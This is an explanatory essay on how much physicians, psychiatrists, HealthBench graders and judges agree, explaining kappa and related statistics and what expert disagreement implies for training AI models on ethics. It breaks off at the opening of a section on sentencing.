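# How much physicians, judges, critics and ethicists agree, and what that says about training AI on ethics

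## Why does agreement between experts matter for training, and how is it measured?

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers then adjust a model's behaviour using judgments about its answers. People, or other models following instructions that people wrote, mark some answers as better than others, and training makes the better ones more likely. A computer can do the marking when a question has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic or in code that either runs or fails, but moral questions have no such check. There is still good reason to train models on ethics, because people ask them moral questions and developers deploy them on tasks in which the models could harm someone. The judgments for that training must at some point come from human raters, meaning people who judge cases for a study or dataset, whether they are physicians, judges,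 critics, philosophers or laypeople. Agreement between raters matters because, if the answer to a case depends on whom the developer happened to ask, a model trained on that answer learns something about the rater as well as the case, and training on that answer alone can't separate the two.

### The objection and the reply

One objection to training AI on ethics is that there is no answer key, and the people who would have to write one disagree constantly. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) give the fullest version in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, though they direct it at the testing of models. They argue that a benchmark, which is a dataset together with a metric, makes sense only if each case has a ground truth, a correct answer with which to compare the model's output. Experts dispute whether ethics has any. Some philosophers hold that moral claims express attitudes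 and so are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni object that anyone who builds a moral benchmark assumes, without argument, that these philosophers are wrong. They do not try to show that the philosophers are right. They add that moral dilemmas, which are often used to test models, have no right answer by design, since philosophers devised them to expose a conflict between principles.

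The objection applies to training as well as testing because training depends on checking answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that developers use a good verifier to train a better generator, which works because checking an answer is easier than producing one. The method can't work for moral questions without a verifier for moral answers. In 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed on the moral competence of language models, researchers compared the model's judgments with some reference answer. But people can reasonably disagree about many moral questions, and then there is often no single correct answer to compare with. Researchers checked in only 10 papers whether a verdict, meaning the final answer on a case, fell within an acceptable range. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to look at the quality and consistency of moral reasoning instead.

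The objection that AI cannot be trained on ethics combines two claims. The first is that there may be no moral facts, which is a philosophical claim that measuring agreement cannot settle. The second is that experts disagree too much for their judgments to be useful. People who raise the objection usually mean the second claim, which is empirical and can be tested by measuring how much experts agree.

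Developers already train models on medicine, law and writing, where experts also disagree and no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, lists medical consultation, legal judgment, creative writing and emotional support among the fields where developers have used reinforcement learning (training by reward) in this way. If expert disagreement ruled out training on ethics, it would rule out training in all of these fields too. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, which defends something by showing that other things we accept have the same fault.

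This defence is only as strong as the similarity between ethics and the fields it is compared with. An opponent can answer that a biopsy or the later course of an illness may settle a disagreement between physicians, while ethics has no such test. Criminal sentencing and literary prizes are closer comparisons, since no later event shows that a sentence should have been four years rather than six. The amount of disagreement matters too. If physicians agreed on 95 percent of cases and ethicists on 55 percent, the comparison would help the opponent. The defence therefore depends on agreement figures for comparable cases, which are harder to find than one might expect.

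### How human judgments become training data

Human judgments reach a model in three main forms, and disagreement does its damage differently in each.

The oldest form is the label. A rater gives a verdict on a case, such as "wrong" or "permissible", and the developer trains the model to predict it. When several raters judge the same case, developers commonly keep the majority answer and discard the rest. Differences between the labels in the training set and the labels the developer is aiming for are called label noise.

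Preference data record which of two model answers a rater preferred. Developers use many such choices to train a separate model, the reward model, to score answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. When raters split evenly over a pair, their choices give the reward model no basis for scoring either answer higher. As Chen and colleagues note, the score also combines several dimensions of quality into one number, so a developer who sees a low score cannot tell whether the raters found the answer false, rude or merely long.

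A rubric is a list of separately checkable criteria that a person or another model uses to grade an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, sorted them into essential, important, optional and pitfall, and used the result directly as the reward for training smaller models. They generated the criteria from reference answers, which ethics lacks. Chen and colleagues describe later work that draws a checklist from the instruction itself, without reference answers. They also report a mathematical result that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some conception of quality.

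The closest thing in ethics is *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning for which 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria covering 1,000 scenarios. A typical criterion is that the response identifies a particular consideration or explains how two considerations bear on each other. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each scenario's rubric. The researchers built it to test models, but the rubrics could in principle also be used to reward answers during training.

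Two of its results bear on the objection. Two experts independently marked whether the responses of three models met the criteria, and their kappa, a measure of agreement explained below, was 0.75, which is high. Other experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions on the same 30 cases, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 on average. Apparently, people who would give different verdicts can still recognise the same good reasoning. But the 0.75 measures agreement only on whether a response meets a criterion, not on whether the criterion and its weight were right. Each rubric had one author and one reviewer, who worked from the author's draft.

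### Pairwise agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of consensus is pairwise agreement, the share of cases on which two randomly chosen raters give the same answer. It can mislead badly. In *Reliability and Measurement Error*, a textbook chapter on medical tests, Newman and Kohn imagine two radiologists who each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal but never pick the same one. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95 percent, but disagree on every X-ray that either one called abnormal.

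The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take out the agreement that arises in this way. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the pairwise agreement. Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each gave the same number of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. Newman and Kohn compare this to drawing red and green jelly beans from a jar. Kappa is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds expected agreement, as a fraction of the gap between expected and perfect agreement. It is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. For the two radiologists, it is roughly zero.

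Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 actions is wrong, and they agree on 90. In one set of actions, both say yes to 45, both say no to 45, and they disagree on 5 in each direction. Each rater says yes to half the cases, so if both answered at random at that rate, they would both say yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of cases and both say no in another 25 percent. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In another set, nearly every action is wrong. Both raters say yes to 85 and no to 5, and they again disagree on 5 in each direction. Each rater now says yes to 90 percent of cases, so expected agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

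| Set of 100 cases | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers split evenly | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Nearly all yes | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The drop reflects a real difference between the two sets, though some statisticians regard it as a paradox because the raters agree on just as many cases as before. In the even set, at least one rater said no to 55 actions, and both said no to 45 of them. In the lopsided set, at least one rater said no to 15 actions, and both said no to only 5. Two people who agree that almost everything on a list is wrong may agree very little on which actions are the exceptions.

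Newman and Kohn give a clinical example of the same effect. Pediatric emergency physicians and surgical residents examined children for signs of appendicitis. They agreed only 65 percent of the time about abdominal tenderness, which roughly 60 percent of the children had, and kappa was 0.34. They agreed 89 percent of the time about whether bowel sounds were absent, which was rare, but kappa was −0.04. Kappa gives the examiners no credit for knowing that the sign is rare, and Newman and Kohn admit that most of us are ambivalent about whether they deserve some.

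*Intrarater Reliability* (Gwet, 2008) describes two other coefficients that are less sensitive to lopsided answers. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient sets expected agreement at one half for any yes-or-no question, and comes to 0.80 for both sets in the table. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, comes to about 0.88 for the lopsided set. So the hundred pairs of answers in the lopsided set yield 0.44, 0.80 or 0.88, depending on which formula the researcher uses.

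Researchers usually translate kappa into words. On the scale of the statisticians Landis and Koch, values up to 0.2 are slight agreement, 0.2 to 0.4 fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. The statistician Douglas Altman kept the same cut-offs but called the lowest band "poor", 0.6 to 0.8 "good" and the highest band "very good". The cut-offs and labels are conventions with no derivation behind them. *MOREBENCH* describes its 0.75 as excellent, but on Altman's scale it is only good. Newman and Kohn think the bands are reasonable for findings that decide which test to order next, but they would hesitate to call 0.81 "almost perfect" between two pathologists whose diagnosis decides whether a patient gets chemotherapy.

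A low kappa is also weaker evidence against the raters than the verbal labels for kappa ranges suggest. In *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, Uebersax (1987) modelled diagnosticians who each independently recognise 80 percent of the sick and correctly clear 80 percent of the healthy. Two such diagnosticians reach a kappa of 0.36 if half the patients are sick, but only 0.17 if one in ten is. Uebersax warned that a researcher who relied on the verbal labels might discard a useful procedure.

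The same arithmetic applies to a split in opinion. If 80 percent of a large pool of raters give the majority answer on every case, two raters drawn at random agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases. If the majority answer is yes in half the cases and no in the other half, kappa is again 0.36. A kappa labeled only "fair" can therefore come from data with a four-to-one majority on every case, which sounds like a broad consensus.

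Uebersax also concluded that kappas may not be comparable when their samples have different proportions of positive and negative cases. Even when those proportions match, kappas for different diagnoses may not be comparable, because the mix of obvious and borderline cases may differ. Comparing a kappa from a cancer clinic with one from a set of trolley problems therefore tells us little until someone has matched the measures and the cases.

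### Several raters, and scores in place of verdicts

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of raters per case. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates expected agreement from the pooled answers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing answers, so it works when each rater has judged only some of the cases, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. On plain yes-or-no data with many raters, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are nearly the same.

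For ordered categories, such as "fine", "questionable" and "seriously wrong", researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. They choose how much credit to give. Newman and Kohn show the effect of this choice using one comparison, in which mothers and clinicians placed 282 girls on a five-stage scale of physical development. Kappa was 0.54 with no partial credit, 0.72 with credit that fell steadily with the distance between the two ratings, and 0.86 with a more generous "quadratic" scheme. They observe that an author who wants a higher kappa can simply switch to quadratic weights, without any improvement in agreement.

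Where raters give numbers, such as prison terms or points for a wine, researchers tend to report a correlation. The ordinary correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, not whether they match. If one rater always gives ten points fewer than another, their correlation is 1 even though they never agree. The correlation also rises when the cases are more varied. In a worked example with a blood glucose meter, Newman and Kohn replace one of ten pairs of readings with two that are far apart, 300 and 600, and the correlation rises from 0.67 to 0.99.

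The intraclass correlation is a better choice for most purposes. Gwet defines it as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from inconsistent scoring. Some versions count a constant gap between raters as disagreement and others do not, so a reader needs to know which one a study used. All versions still rise when the cases are more spread out.

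### Agreement with others and agreement with oneself

Self-consistency is how closely one rater's repeated judgments of the same case match, as distinct from consensus between different raters. Researchers measure it by showing a rater the same cases twice and applying the same statistics they use for consensus. In an example that Gwet adapts from a clinical study, a medical student examined 100 people for lung abnormalities on two occasions and reached the same finding for 89 of them, a kappa of about 0.67.

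Agreement between raters and each rater's consistency with their own earlier answers are most informative side by side. Suppose that raters agree with one another on 70 percent of cases. If each of them also repeats their own answers only 70 percent of the time, they may well be interchangeable, all wavering over the same hard cases. Their disagreement would then be random and would average out with more raters or more cases. If each repeats their own answers 98 percent of the time, the disagreement is nearly all systematic, because they hold different standards or values, and asking them again will produce the same split. Kappa between raters is the same in both situations. This is a reason to distrust any argument for or against training on ethics that rests on a consensus figure alone, because the amount of data needed at a given level of agreement depends on which situation applies.

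Self-consistency is hard to measure because a rater who remembers a case may repeat the earlier answer just to be consistent. Vivid moral dilemmas are presumably easier to remember than X-rays. Studies that hide the repeated cases among many others are more trustworthy.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, a book by Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, divides the disagreement further. In its hypothetical example, two judges in the same courthouse each sentence the same ten offenders.

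Level noise is a difference in judges' average severity. If Judge A gives three offenders 4, 6 and 8 years and Judge B gives them 6, 8 and 10, they rank the offenders identically, but Judge B is harsher. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges react to particular cases, as when one is lenient with the young and another is unforgiving of repeat offenders. If Judge B instead gives 8, 6 and 4 years, the two judges are equally severe on average but rank the offenders in opposite order. Occasion noise is variation within a single judge, who might give the same offender 6 years when rested and 7 when tired.

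*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), an editorial for cancer specialists, gives the formulas for combining these quantities. Total noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, and pattern noise includes occasion noise. If level noise is 3 months and pattern noise is 4 months, total noise is 5 months, and removing all the level noise would reduce the total only to 4 months.

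Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three kinds, and that it reflects individuals' values, preferences and tastes. A developer can correct for level noise by adjusting for each rater's average, and can reduce occasion noise by asking again. Neither method removes stable pattern noise, and in moral judgment much of it may be what people mean by having a moral outlook. The word "noise" is tendentious here, because Kahneman and his co-authors define it as unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical. That definition fits two judges applying one criminal code, but a Kantian and a utilitarian dispute whether they should give identical answers.

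However, this kind of disagreement also occurs where nobody doubts that there is an answer. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had several people label questions that require only common sense, such as whether "He drinks milk" is a plausible sentence. They found level and pattern noise both in a careful laboratory setting and among paid online workers. The noise could change estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent and estimates of ChatGPT's by more than 4 percent.

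Like kappa, their first formula for pattern noise is affected by how common each label is. Even when raters agree perfectly on every sentence, it gives 0.49 for a dataset in which 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 0.30 for one in which 90 are. They had to develop a version that equals zero when raters agree perfectly.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can be on average, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, one of them must be wrong. Two raters who agree on 60 percent of cases therefore make at least 40 errors between them in every 100 cases, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 80 percent. But two raters can also agree on every case and be wrong each time. Sibony and Sunstein compare this to five shooters whose shots land in a tight cluster well away from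 the bullseye. Statisticians call this bias, and it contributes to total error just as noise does, since average squared error is bias squared plus noise squared.

Doctors can sometimes check a judgment against the facts, as when a surgeon opens the abdomen and finds out whether the scan was right, but ethics has no comparable check. Raters in a slave-holding society might have agreed closely that slavery was permissible, with high kappas and steady answers from month to month. LaCroix and Luccioni argue something similar about the Moral Machine, an online game that collected people's views on whom a driverless car should spare. In their view, a model that matches the players' average answer matches a sociological fact about the players, and it does not follow that the car ought to act that way. High agreement among raters makes it plausible that a model can learn their standard, but showing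 that the standard is good takes a separate argument.

Agreement on verdicts also doesn't establish agreement on reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected labels and rationales from human raters and a range of language models for 500 cases from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral scenarios. The models often matched the human majority's labels, but even then their rationales gave more or less attention to harm, respect, promise-keeping, justice and desert than the human raters' did. Two people can differ in the same way. Both may call a broken promise wrong, one because it hurt somebody and the other because promises are binding. A dataset of verdicts will record them as agreeing unless it includes a broken promise that hurt no one.

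## How often do physicians agree about the same patient?

Medicine is a natural first comparison for ethics because hardly anyone concludes from physicians' disagreements that medical judgment is worthless or that a model couldn't learn it. Researchers have measured how much physicians agree when reading tissue slides, diagnosing psychiatric patients from interviews, and grading a chatbot's answers to health questions. The results range from near-perfect agreement to agreement no better than chance. Much of this variation comes from which cases the researchers chose, and some from which statistic they reported.

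### Breast biopsies

A pathologist diagnoses a breast biopsy by examining a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. The main categories, from least to most serious, are benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

In the B-Path study, described in The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, Joann Elmore of the University of Washington and colleagues tested agreement on these categories. They asked 115 practising pathologists from eight US states to read 60 slides each, one slide per case, from a pool of 240. Three experienced breast pathologists had read all 240 independently and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. The 115 pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3 percent of their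 6,900 readings, but the rate varied widely by category.

| Panel's diagnosis | Biopsies | Readings that matched the panel | Second readings that matched the pathologist's own first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | – |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 53% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | 92% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of cases. Elmore and colleagues drew biopsies at random within each category, but they deliberately included far more atypia and DCIS than a pathologist normally sees, to measure agreement on those categories precisely. Atypia made up 30 percent of the test set, against 4 to 10 percent of biopsies in practice. The ASCO Post reports that when the researchers reweighted the results to match the biopsies of American women in their fifties, the share of diagnoses that the panel would confirm rose to 92.3 percent. Even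 after reweighting, the panel would downgrade more than half of the atypia diagnoses.

The rate at which pathologists matched the panel also doesn't show how often they agreed with each other. If they had all made the same mistakes, they would have agreed with each other perfectly and still matched the panel only 75 percent of the time. The panel members' own first readings give a better idea of how often two experts agree. All three members independently chose the same category for 180 of the 240 slides, or 75 percent. On each of the other slides, at most one of the three pairs agreed, so on average two members agreed on between 75 and 83 percent of the slides.

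In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists estimated what share of the tumour cells on lung cancer slides carried PD-L1, a protein doctors use to help decide who should get immunotherapy. Any two of them put a slide in the same category 75 percent of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.61), though their estimates differed by only 8 percentage points on average. The categories have cutoffs at 1 and 50 percent, so two pathologists with nearly the same estimate could put a slide in different categories. A yes-or-no label in any field can exaggerate disagreement in this way.

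The last column of the table shows how often pathologists repeated their own diagnosis when they read the same breast material again, as cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. On atypia, they matched their own earlier reading only slightly more often than the B-Path pathologists matched the panel. The two columns come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little, but the similar rates suggest that much of the disagreement over atypia is random. Adding more readers wouldn't remove all of the disagreement, because the errors leaned toward milder diagnoses. The B-Path pathologists gave the panel's atypia slides a milder diagnosis 35 percent of the time and a more serious one 17 percent.

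### Psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists diagnose mostly from what patients tell them, using criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Before publishing the fifth edition in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested whether two clinicians would reach the same diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes how 279 clinicians at 11 academic centres interviewed 2,246 patients. More than 86 percent of the patients had a second interview, four hours to two weeks later, with a clinician who did not know the first one's conclusion. Many of the clinicians were psychologists, social workers or nurses, so the trials measured agreement among mental health professionals, not only physicians.

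*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports usable results for 23 diagnoses. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), 0.69 for autism spectrum disorder and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It was 0.46 for schizophrenia and only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. It was almost exactly zero for a proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression in adults.

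The researchers rated the reliability of 14 of the 23 diagnoses "good" or "very good." They counted anything from 0.40 up as at least good, whereas Landis and Koch would call 0.40 to 0.60 moderate.

Kappa and the share of patients with a diagnosis together determine pairwise agreement. For the version of kappa used in the trials, the formula is

pairwise agreement = 1 − 2 × P × (1 − P) × (1 − kappa)

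where P is the share of patients with the diagnosis. Applying it to one site in Houston, where clinicians assessed the same group of patients for several disorders, gives the last column below.

| Diagnosis at the Houston site | Share of patients | Kappa | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 42% | 0.69 | 85% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 29% | 0.40 | 75% |
| Major depression | 36% | 0.25 | 65% |
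| Borderline personality disorder | 8% | 0.34 | 90% |
| Mild traumatic brain injury | 8% | 0.36 | 91% |

Clinicians agreed most often about brain injury and borderline personality disorder, mainly because few patients had either. Agreement about depression was low on both measures. Pairs of clinicians disagreed about whether the patient had depression in roughly one case in three.

Regier and colleagues think overlapping disorders explain part of this. Most of the Houston patients who had PTSD, depression, an alcohol disorder or generalized anxiety had more than one of them. One clinician might diagnose all four in a patient, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would then agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three, though they may have noticed the same symptoms and differ only in how they classify them.

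Agreement also depended on where the interviews took place. Kappa for depression ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four adult sites. For bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and for borderline personality disorder it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Earlier studies varied as widely. Psychiatric Times' *Inter-Rater Reliability in Psychiatric Diagnosis* cites one that found a kappa of 0.83 for four common diagnoses and another that found 0.22 for schizoaffective disorder, compared with 0.50 in the DSM-5 trials. A single number for "agreement in psychiatry" would therefore mean little.

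The trials were a hard test because the researchers included patients with several disorders, whom earlier field trials had often excluded, and let clinicians interview in their usual way. The second clinician also relied on a new interview, in which the patient might add or omit something. Some of the disagreement must come from these differences in evidence. People who label a moral dataset normally all read the same text, so the 0.28 for depression probably understates how much clinicians would agree if they also judged identical evidence.

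### Grading AI answers to health questions

The task closest to AI training is grading a model's answers. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models handle health conversations. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test contains 5,000 conversations, which OpenAI selected for difficulty, and 48,562 different criteria for judging the answers.

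For *HealthBench*, physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. In one example, about a patient starting insulin, an answer earns 5 points for explaining why the patient needs the drug. GPT-4.1, a language model, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

OpenAI had physicians grade some answers too, to find out whether GPT-4.1 could be trusted with the grading. The physicians used 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer recommends urgent care in an emergency. The dataset has 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a "case" is one criterion applied to one answer. Usually two physicians judged each case.

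In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) cite OpenAI's report that physicians agreed with one another 55 to 75 percent of the time. They reanalysed the dataset and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, which implies about 77.5 percent agreement. The figures probably differ because they are based on different statistics. OpenAI assessed graders with macro F1, on which physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation.

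Macro F1 for two graders is the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The "met" score is twice the number of cases that both graders marked "met", divided by the total number of "met" marks they gave. The "not met" score is calculated the same way. Suppose that in 100 cases two physicians both say "met" 66 times, both say "not met" 12 times and disagree 22 times, which is close to the real proportions. The score is 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.69, although the physicians agreed on 78 cases.

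Physicians marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77 percent of their marks, almost exactly as often as they match one another. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.44, because macro F1 gives the rarer answer as much weight as the common one. Kappa also corrects for this imbalance, and is a little below 0.4 for the physicians.

### What the physicians disagreed about

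Borgohain and Mariathas then fitted a statistical model that divides the variance in grades into a part associated with the physician, a part associated with the criterion, and a remainder.

The physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation. Hardly any physicians were consistently harsh or lenient, so level noise was small. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven outliers, but removing their grades lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. A developer would gain almost nothing here by screening out strict graders or adjusting for their severity.

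The criterion explained 15.8 percent, which mainly reflects that models meet some criteria more easily than others. It explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed.

That left 81.8 percent of the variance in grades unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of this as pattern noise and occasion noise, which overstates the noise. Their model has no separate term for the individual case, so the unexplained variance also includes real differences between answers that both physicians recognised, as when both mark a good answer "met" and a poor one "not met". The 22.5 percent rate of disagreement implies that differences between physicians grading the same case make up roughly 60 percent of the total variance. About a quarter of the unexplained variance therefore reflects agreement between physicians.

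We also can't tell from the data how much of the true disagreement is random rather than systematic, because no physician graded the same case twice. Almost all the cases had just two graders, so a disputed case usually has no majority.

Most of the obvious explanations for disagreement failed. Disagreement rates did not differ reliably between medical specialties, though Borgohain and Mariathas could have missed an effect of grading within one's own specialty, because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. A program that compared the full texts of the cases predicted disputes no better than chance.

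Value judgments seem to explain little of the disagreement, which matters for ethics in particular. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the criteria into factual, procedural and normative, where normative criteria are those that call for an evaluation. Physicians disagreed more often about the normative criteria, but a statistical model that combined this feature with the length of the criterion and of the answer explained only about 1 percent of the variation in disagreement. The finding is tentative because the language models often disagreed about which criteria were normative (kappa 0.43), and an inconsistent classification can hide an effect.

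Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately tagged many of the conversations by the type of uncertainty they involved. In some, more information could resolve the uncertainty, for example when a symptom went unmentioned or a question was ambiguous. Others involved only uncertainty that medicine cannot resolve. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases in dispute | Odds of dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
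|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. The physicians were grading an answer, not solving the case, so two doctors who would treat a patient differently could still agree that a good answer should mention both treatments and admit that the evidence is mixed. Consistent with this, conversations that test whether the model hedges appropriately had the lowest rate of disagreement of the seven themes, 19.2 percent, and those that test whether it asks for more context had the highest, 30 percent. In *MOREBENCH*, moral philosophers' opposing arguments scored equally well, which gives some reason to expect the same in ethics.

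When a patient's age is missing, by contrast, each physician may assume a different age. This kind of disagreement is easy to reduce, because the person who writes the case can add the missing fact. Adding missing facts would not prevent most disputes, though. The uncertainty tags explained only 3.4 percent of the variation in disputes, and about one in eight conversations with no uncertainty still produced a dispute.

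### How the model grader compared

GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' grades, and OpenAI concluded that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Later researchers have reproduced the result. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on the full dataset. The model scored 0.698, while individual physicians scored 0.672 when compared with their colleagues.

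*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, made a smaller comparison using 52 of the original English cases. Physicians scored 0.728, higher than the several model graders tested, which scored 0.667 to 0.674. On the Japanese material, two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of the criteria, slightly less often than in the original. Their kappa was higher, however, at 0.51, because they marked about as many criteria "not met" as "met". Their differences did not cancel out when the points were added up, and the total scores that two physicians gave the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

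No grader can match both physicians when they disagree, which limits how high a grader can score. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this limit mostly explains GPT-4.1's score of 0.709, but the limit is higher than that. A grader that matched the physicians whenever they were unanimous, and marked every disputed criterion "not met", would score about 0.86. GPT-4.1 must therefore have disagreed with the physicians on a fair number of cases where they agreed with each other. "As good as a physician" here means as good as one physician at predicting another's judgment, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

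Other work suggests that model graders can do better, at least on different material. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, compared its own model grader with two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. The grader scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. However, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) cautions that even strong models can grade the same answer inconsistently with one another. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a specific conversation, and concluded that no single correction would make the two graders' scores comparable. A model trained on such grades learns the tendencies of its particular grader as well as the physicians' standard.

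### Which of these judgments has an outside check?

In much of medicine, a biopsy, an autopsy or the course of the illness eventually shows which physician was right. A critic could accept all these figures and still argue that this makes medicine different from ethics, but it is more true of some of the three judgments here than of others.

A tissue diagnosis can be partly checked against a scan. Doctors usually use the biopsy to check the radiologist's reading, but a conflict between the two can expose an error in either. In *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, scan and biopsy were consistent in 707 of 766 cases. Another 46 biopsies showed lesions of uncertain potential, and only 13 conflicted with the scan. Surgery and later scans provide more evidence. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar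 cell lesions* describes ten difficult biopsies that British and Irish experts reviewed for atypia. In all ten cases, the tissue that surgeons or radiologists later removed was benign and the next annual mammogram was normal.

Even so, these outcomes don't show whether the original slides contained atypia, because atypia only raises the risk of cancer, and the biopsy may have removed all the abnormal cells. Following thousands of patients could show whose diagnoses best predict cancer, but not who is right about a single slide. The B-Path study used its panel's consensus as the reference diagnosis instead of outcomes, and Elmore and colleagues acknowledged that they had no evidence that the panel predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists did. The ASCO Post quotes them as saying that for these borderline lesions "there is not always a 'right' or 'wrong' diagnosis".

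Psychiatric Times notes that psychiatry has few laboratory or imaging tests to confirm a diagnosis. An autopsy can reveal the brain disease behind a dementia, but nothing comparable exists for depression. Researchers can check whether patients with the same diagnosis respond to the same treatments or have similar family histories. The results are evidence of whether the category is useful, but they rarely show which of two clinicians was right about a particular patient. Regier and colleagues warn that clinicians could consistently agree on a symptom such as fever without identifying any single disease.

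The HealthBench grades have no outside check. There is usually no real patient whose recovery anyone could follow, because OpenAI generated some of the conversations by computer and got others from people trying to expose models' mistakes. A researcher could compare a factual criterion with a clinical guideline, but only a grader can decide whether an answer explained the need for insulin well enough. Developers still rely on such judgments. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a similar test for mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts and released in September 2026.

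Clinicians reached a kappa of 0.67 on PTSD without a laboratory test, so high agreement doesn't require an outside check, and the atypia results show that a partial check doesn't guarantee it. But the critic is partly right, because pathologists agreed best on invasive cancer, where surgery and the progress of the disease give the clearest feedback. Generations of such feedback have presumably shaped the criteria that all pathologists learn, and moral philosophers have had no equivalent.

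## How far apart are judges when they sentence the same offender?

Sentencing is more like ethics than reading a biopsy is, because sentences have no outside check. A new crime may suggest that a sentence failed to deter the offender, but it doesn't show what the offender deserved for the old one. Judges also disagree widely about sentences, even when they work from the same file.

### Fifty judges and the same files

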